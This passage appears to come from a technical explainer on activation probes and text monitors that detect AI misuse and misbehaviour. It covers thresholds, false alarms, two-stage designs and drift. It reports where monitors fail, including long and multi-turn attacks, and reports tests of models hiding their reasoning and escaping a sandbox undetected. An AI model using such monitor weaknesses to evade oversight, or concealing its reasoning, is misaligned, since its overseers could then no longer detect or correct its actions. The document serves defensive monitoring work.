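Alpman and Altun advise developers to retrain the probe whenever they still have the original texts. A transferred mean-difference probe was only as good as one trained on four or fewer labelled examples from the new model for XSTest, 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for a set of mathematics problems. Transfer is useful mainly when the training texts are private, deleted or held by another company.

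Probes for properties that depend on the model's behaviour are harder to transfer. Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. The mean-difference probe had an AUROC of 0.78 when trained on the new model and 0.71 when transferred, while logistic regression had 0.82 and 0.62. Performance fell partly because the models gave in on different prompts. Their labels agreed only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Even a perfectly translated probe would have predicted the old model's behaviour rather than the new one's. For sycophancy, and probably for deception and reward hacking too, a developer therefore needs fresh labels from the new model, at least to test the transferred probe.

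## Setting the alarm threshold and running the monitor

Bad behaviour is usually too rare to provide many examples, so developers set a probe's alarm threshold using harmless traffic. They run a large sample through the model and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of the sample, such as 1%, scores above it. They then measure how many of their available examples of bad behaviour the probe catches at that threshold.

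### Choosing a false-positive rate

A small sample gives an unreliable threshold. With 1,000 harmless examples, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the ten highest scores, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. Stricter thresholds need far more data. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe and three text monitors at Reflection AI. One text monitor flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.12%, or 1,200 false alarms in a million harmless sessions.

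The developer also has to decide whether the false-alarm rate applies to single steps or whole sessions. If a probe flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, a harmless session of 50 steps has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Since a single alarm can interrupt a user's work, Alfano and colleagues set their threshold so that at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data contained an alarm. They used separate thresholds for the user's requests and the model's replies and actions, because harmless requests score differently from harmless replies and actions.

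Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold for their Gemini probes by putting a price on each kind of error. On the validation data, the weights were 50 for flagging ordinary prompts and 5 for missing attacks:

loss = (50 × false-positive rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55.

A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary prompts and misses 10% of attacks has a loss of 1.8%. Lowering the threshold to miss only 5% of attacks would increase the loss to 2.3% if it also doubled the false-positive rate to 2%. The weights reflect Google's view that attacks are very rare and that ordinary requests should almost never be blocked. A developer who expected worse harm from each missed attack would give misses more weight and get a lower threshold.

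### Why the threshold drifts

The chosen false-positive rate holds only for traffic like the calibration sample. Suppose scores on harmless traffic follow a bell curve, and the threshold flags 1% of them. If those scores rise by half a standard deviation on average because users send different material, the false-positive rate rises to 3.4%, and a full standard deviation raises it to 9.2%. A downward shift is harder to notice because false alarms become rarer while the probe misses more bad cases.

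Alfano and colleagues measured how much one fixed threshold varies across sources of harmless traffic:

| Harmless sessions | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Real users' coding sessions from an outside dataset | 0.6% |
| Synthetic sessions | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% |
| Cybersecurity conversations from the vendor Handshake | 9.6% |
| Agent sessions from the security company Gray Swan | 19.3% |

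The last figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points. Across their main test set, which contains the last four sources, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions, close to the 5% target. But that average would understate the false alarm rate at a security company whose staff mostly send traffic like that in the last two rows.

### How many alarms are real

Even if a probe's false-positive rate stays steady, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose an agent takes a million steps, of which 100 are bad, and the probe catches 94% of bad steps at a 1% false-positive rate. It raises 94 true alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If a person spends two minutes on each alarm, checking them all takes 336 hours.

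A second-stage monitor can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a text monitor reads only the 10,093 steps that the probe flags, and that it catches 90% of bad steps and flags 1% of harmless ones. If the two monitors' errors are independent, 85 true and 100 false alarms remain, which a person can check in about six hours. Independence here means that the text monitor is no more likely to flag a harmless step if the probe also flagged it.

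This assumption is doubtful, because both monitors may react to the same alarming words. The last row below shows what happens if the text monitor also flags 20% of the probe's false alarms:

| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 94 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| With text monitor, independent errors | 85 | 100 | 46% |
| With text monitor, shared errors | 85 | 2,000 | 4% |

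Some evidence on shared errors comes from Anthropic's filter for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two fine-tuned language-model classifiers. The probe's scores agreed less with the better classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so a probe and a text classifier make a better pair than two text classifiers. But lower agreement does not show that their errors are independent. Agreement was also measured on attempts to extract dangerous information, so it is little evidence of whether the monitors raise false alarms on the same harmless requests. A developer can measure that directly by running both monitors on a sample of harmless traffic.

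### Prompts far longer than the training data

Google's probes for cyberattack requests show how badly a change in traffic can affect a monitor. Kramár and colleagues trained on prompts of under 10,000 tokens, then tested on prompts that averaged more than 900,000, made by adding whole code repositories to a request. The table gives error rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text monitor, and six probes:

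| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.4% |
| Highest-scoring tokens (MultiMax) | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.4% |
| Highest rolling average | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
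| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 1.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.0% |

The linear probe missed nearly every long attack because averaging across tokens diluted the short request. Kramár and colleagues say the attention probe raises too many alarms on long inputs, but in these results it raises too few. Using only the highest-scoring tokens fixes the misses but causes more false alarms, and one larger version of this design flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

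Their chosen probe is a compromise that computes attention-weighted averages over ten-token windows and takes the highest. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models write and improve programs, found a design that did about as well. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. Retraining each design from 100 random starting points and keeping the best version typically cut the weighted error by 0.3 percentage points, while switching from the linear probe to the best design cut it by 3.9.

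Even with a better design, the chosen probe missed 26% of conversations that became malicious over several turns, although its training data included some of these attacks. It also flagged 11% of similar conversations that stayed harmless. No single design was best on every test set. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad coverage needs varied training data as well as a suitable design. Their study covers only users' prompts, so it doesn't show how well these probes would work on a chain of thought or a reply.

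### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

Google's two-stage monitor gives the probe two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and passes the rest to a language model. One pairing of a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. The best setting sent 8% of prompts to Flash. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Google used the findings when it put probes into Gemini, but the published error rates come from test sets rather than live use.

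For a month starting in December 2025, Anthropic ran its monitor on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of those refusals would have been correct, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of traffic wrongly refused.

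The classifier doesn't simply confirm or cancel the probe's alarm. The system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the system refuses when this total is above 0, and the probe scores an exchange 4 while the classifier scores it −3. The total is 0.85, so the system refuses. A rule that required both monitors to flag an exchange would have let it through. In tests on recorded attacks, a combination of a probe and a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

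The system needs about one fortieth of the computation of an earlier one that ran a Haiku-sized classifier on everything. People made 198,000 attempts to break it, and one got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. The previous two-stage system, which had no probe, had five such failures in 569,000 attempts. At that rate we would expect 1.7 failures in 198,000 attempts, so one failure is weak evidence that the new system is more robust.

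### Raising the alarm at the right moment

A monitor that stops a reply midway has to score each token as the model writes it, but training labels often cover a whole exchange. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the predicted probability of danger for the shared paragraph towards 50%, because the same activations have opposite labels.

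Cunningham and colleagues fixed this by weighting each token's loss by e^s, where s is the probe's current score. A token that scores 2 counts 148 times as much as one that scores −3. The harmless opening of a dangerous exchange therefore has almost no effect on training, while any high-scoring token in a harmless exchange has a large one. They also averaged scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that a single odd token couldn't raise an alarm. Each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most.

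Alfano and colleagues used a language model to divide each agent session into passages, such as one request or one action with the reasoning behind it, and label each passage separately. They measured the results with a version of AUROC that counts only false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing still scores 0.5. Probes trained on passage labels scored 0.84 to 0.90 at picking out harmful passages, while otherwise identical probes trained on one label per session scored 0.60 to 0.65. The probes trained on session labels were slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any harm. A developer who only wants to find suspicious accounts can therefore use the cheaper session labels, but one who wants to interrupt an agent needs passage labels.

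Good detection doesn't guarantee an early warning. At the 5% setting, the first alarm in the 2,828 harmful test sessions came:

| First alarm | Share of harmful sessions |
|---|---|
| Before the first harmful passage | 10% |
| During it | 56% |
| After it | 28% |
| Never | 6% |

Some of the early alarms may have been right only by chance, since they came in passages labelled harmless. A late alarm can still limit the damage, but it can't restore a deleted database.

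### From simulated tools to real ones

Alfano and colleagues' Iris Cyber Probe reads one layer of Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model, and keeps a running memory of the conversation. Many of its training sessions are synthetic. In some of these, the agent's commands actually run in an isolated environment, while in others a language model makes up the results. Simulating the results is cheaper and can cover settings that would be hard to rebuild, such as a power plant's servers, but the simulated results can contradict each other in long sessions.

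Training the probe on simulated tools instead of real ones made little difference. On sessions with real tools, a probe trained on simulated tools scored 0.892 on the restricted AUROC and one trained on real tools scored 0.903, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Which model wrote the training conversations mattered more. On Beam's sessions, a probe trained on sessions from DeepSeek V4.1 scored 0.897, and one trained on Beam's sessions scored 0.926.

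Scores fell most when the training data came only from the synthetic campaign. A probe trained this way scored 0.937 on new synthetic sessions but 0.698 on deployment and vendor data. Replacing part of the training set with deployment and vendor sessions, while keeping its size about the same, raised the score on deployment and vendor data to 0.836 and lowered the score on synthetic sessions by only 0.007. These results don't show that simulated tools are enough in general, because the simulated and real sessions came from the same campaign and had similar goals.

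### When there are only a few bad examples

Reflection AI had more than 230,000 harmful passages for training, but a developer looking for deception in a mostly honest model might have only three confirmed cases and thousands of ordinary conversations. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the developer should train on all the ordinary conversations or only as many as there are confirmed cases.

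One study trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers, using 1 to 10 positive examples. For the five best types of probe, adding many negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, compared with balanced training. At a 1% false-positive rate, it increased the share of positives caught by 9 percentage points on spam and 3 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gains almost disappeared. Extra negatives probably help because a handful can't capture how much harmless examples vary. The linear probes were also trained with equal total weight on each class, so with 3 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counted as much as about 583 negatives.

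Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as adding as many real ones. Increasing the number 10- or 20-fold made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the style of the generated emails.

"Reliable" in the title overstates these results. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the honesty task tested the probes on more examples from the same benchmark. When the spam probes were tested on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives reduced the share of spam caught at a 1% false-positive rate by 3 percentage points. The study supports keeping all the ordinary data when positives are scarce, but it doesn't show that three examples of deception are enough for a probe to catch a new kind.

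### Probes and text monitors that read the reasoning

The Reflection AI study compares its probe with text monitors that are given both the agent's reasoning and its actions. At the 5% setting, the probe caught 93% of harmful passages, compared with 73% for Kimi K3, the best text monitor at this setting. But the probe also flagged 10.8% of harmless passages, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. For whole sessions the two were nearly equal, with the probe catching 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 catching 92.6%, at similar false-positive rates.

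The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the same language model labelled both the training and the test data, using many calls per passage to apply a detailed policy. The probe could learn that model's labelling patterns from a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 had to classify each passage in one call with the policy in its prompt.

Text monitors did better on single requests that weren't part of a long session. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 68% of harmful requests and flagged 15 of 750 harmless ones. Kimi K3 caught 58% of the harmful requests and flagged only 1 of the harmless ones. Where almost all requests are harmless, most developers would prefer Kimi K3 if they could afford to run it.

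The probe needs about 690,000 arithmetic operations per token. Kimi K3 needs about 208 billion, or 300,000 times as many, and may have to read the same conversation repeatedly. The probe slows the service more than its arithmetic alone would, because the service has to hold back each token until its score arrives. With 64 users at once, the probe reduced output by 4.8% when it shared the model's four graphics processors, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Alfano and colleagues' headline figure of a 0.6% reduction requires a fifth processor for the probe, which lowers output per processor by about 20%.

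Text monitors and probes also miss different things. A text monitor can't detect what the model doesn't write, but it can explain its verdict, and a developer can add a rule by editing its prompt. A probe may detect something that the text leaves out, but only if it resembles the probe's training data. The probe outputs only a number, and adding a rule usually requires newly labeled data.

The benefit of combining the probe with the text monitor depends on the rule for raising an alarm. Requiring both to flag a step, as in the earlier calculation, removes false alarms but also loses nine of the probe's 94 true ones. Requiring only one to flag it would catch 99 of the 100 bad steps if errors were independent, but it would produce about 19,900 false alarms, and the text monitor would have to read all million steps. That could be justified when an agent can do irreversible damage, but not for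 ordinary chat.

### Text monitors have less to work with

Text monitors work best when models write down their reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitors that read the chain of thought do better than monitors that see only actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. Both advantages shrink if models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

AISI reported in December 2026 that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than it expected. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked these properties in AISI's tests of unreleased models (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

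According to a Chinese news summary of the report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary use.

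In another test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

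Developers have found the same. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning has dropped markedly. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for causes. Better base models and some architectural changes improve models' ability to reason without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can improve their ability to control what they write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability but expects larger models to be harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

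These trends strengthen the case for probes, since a model that reasons without writing still computes activations. But they don't show that current probes can read such reasoning, and a probe trained on written reasoning may not work on unwritten reasoning. Probes can also lose accuracy when someone tries to evade them or when developers train a model against them.

### Routine checks

The easiest check is to track the share of traffic the probe flags, separately for each source. Bad cases are so rare that almost all alarms are false, so the alarm rate is a good estimate of the false-positive rate that needs no labels. If the alarm rate rises from 1% to 3%, someone should read a sample of the new alarms to see whether the traffic has changed or an attack is under way.

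If the traffic has changed, the developer should reset the threshold on a recent sample, after reading the highest-scoring examples to check for bad steps. Suppose the aim is to flag 0.01% of traffic, or 100 steps in a million, and a sample of a million steps contains 200 bad ones that all score above the harmless ones. If the threshold were set automatically, as though every step in the sample were harmless, it would fall in the middle of the bad steps, and the probe would miss half of them.

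Missed cases are much harder to find. In the earlier example, the probe misses six bad steps among the 989,907 it doesn't flag, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged steps would contain an average of 0.06 bad steps. Reviewers will find more by sampling heavily just below the threshold and by running a text monitor on a small random share of all traffic, but they have to correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate the overall miss rate. A developer should also keep a set of confirmed bad cases and regularly run the probe on them. With 100 cases, a measured detection rate of 94% is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, so the developer could notice a serious failure but not a gradual decline.

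The developer should retest the probe after every model update, even if the probe's ranking looks unchanged, because a small update can greatly increase false alarms on harmless prompts. The developer should run the saved harmless traffic through the new model to reset the threshold, then run the confirmed bad cases to see how many the probe still catches. Testing for properties such as deception also requires fresh examples from the new model. The same tests should be repeated after an update to the second-stage monitor. In a system like Anthropic's, which adds the two monitors' scores, a second-stage monitor that gives slightly higher scores would change which conversations the system refuses even if the probe stayed the same.
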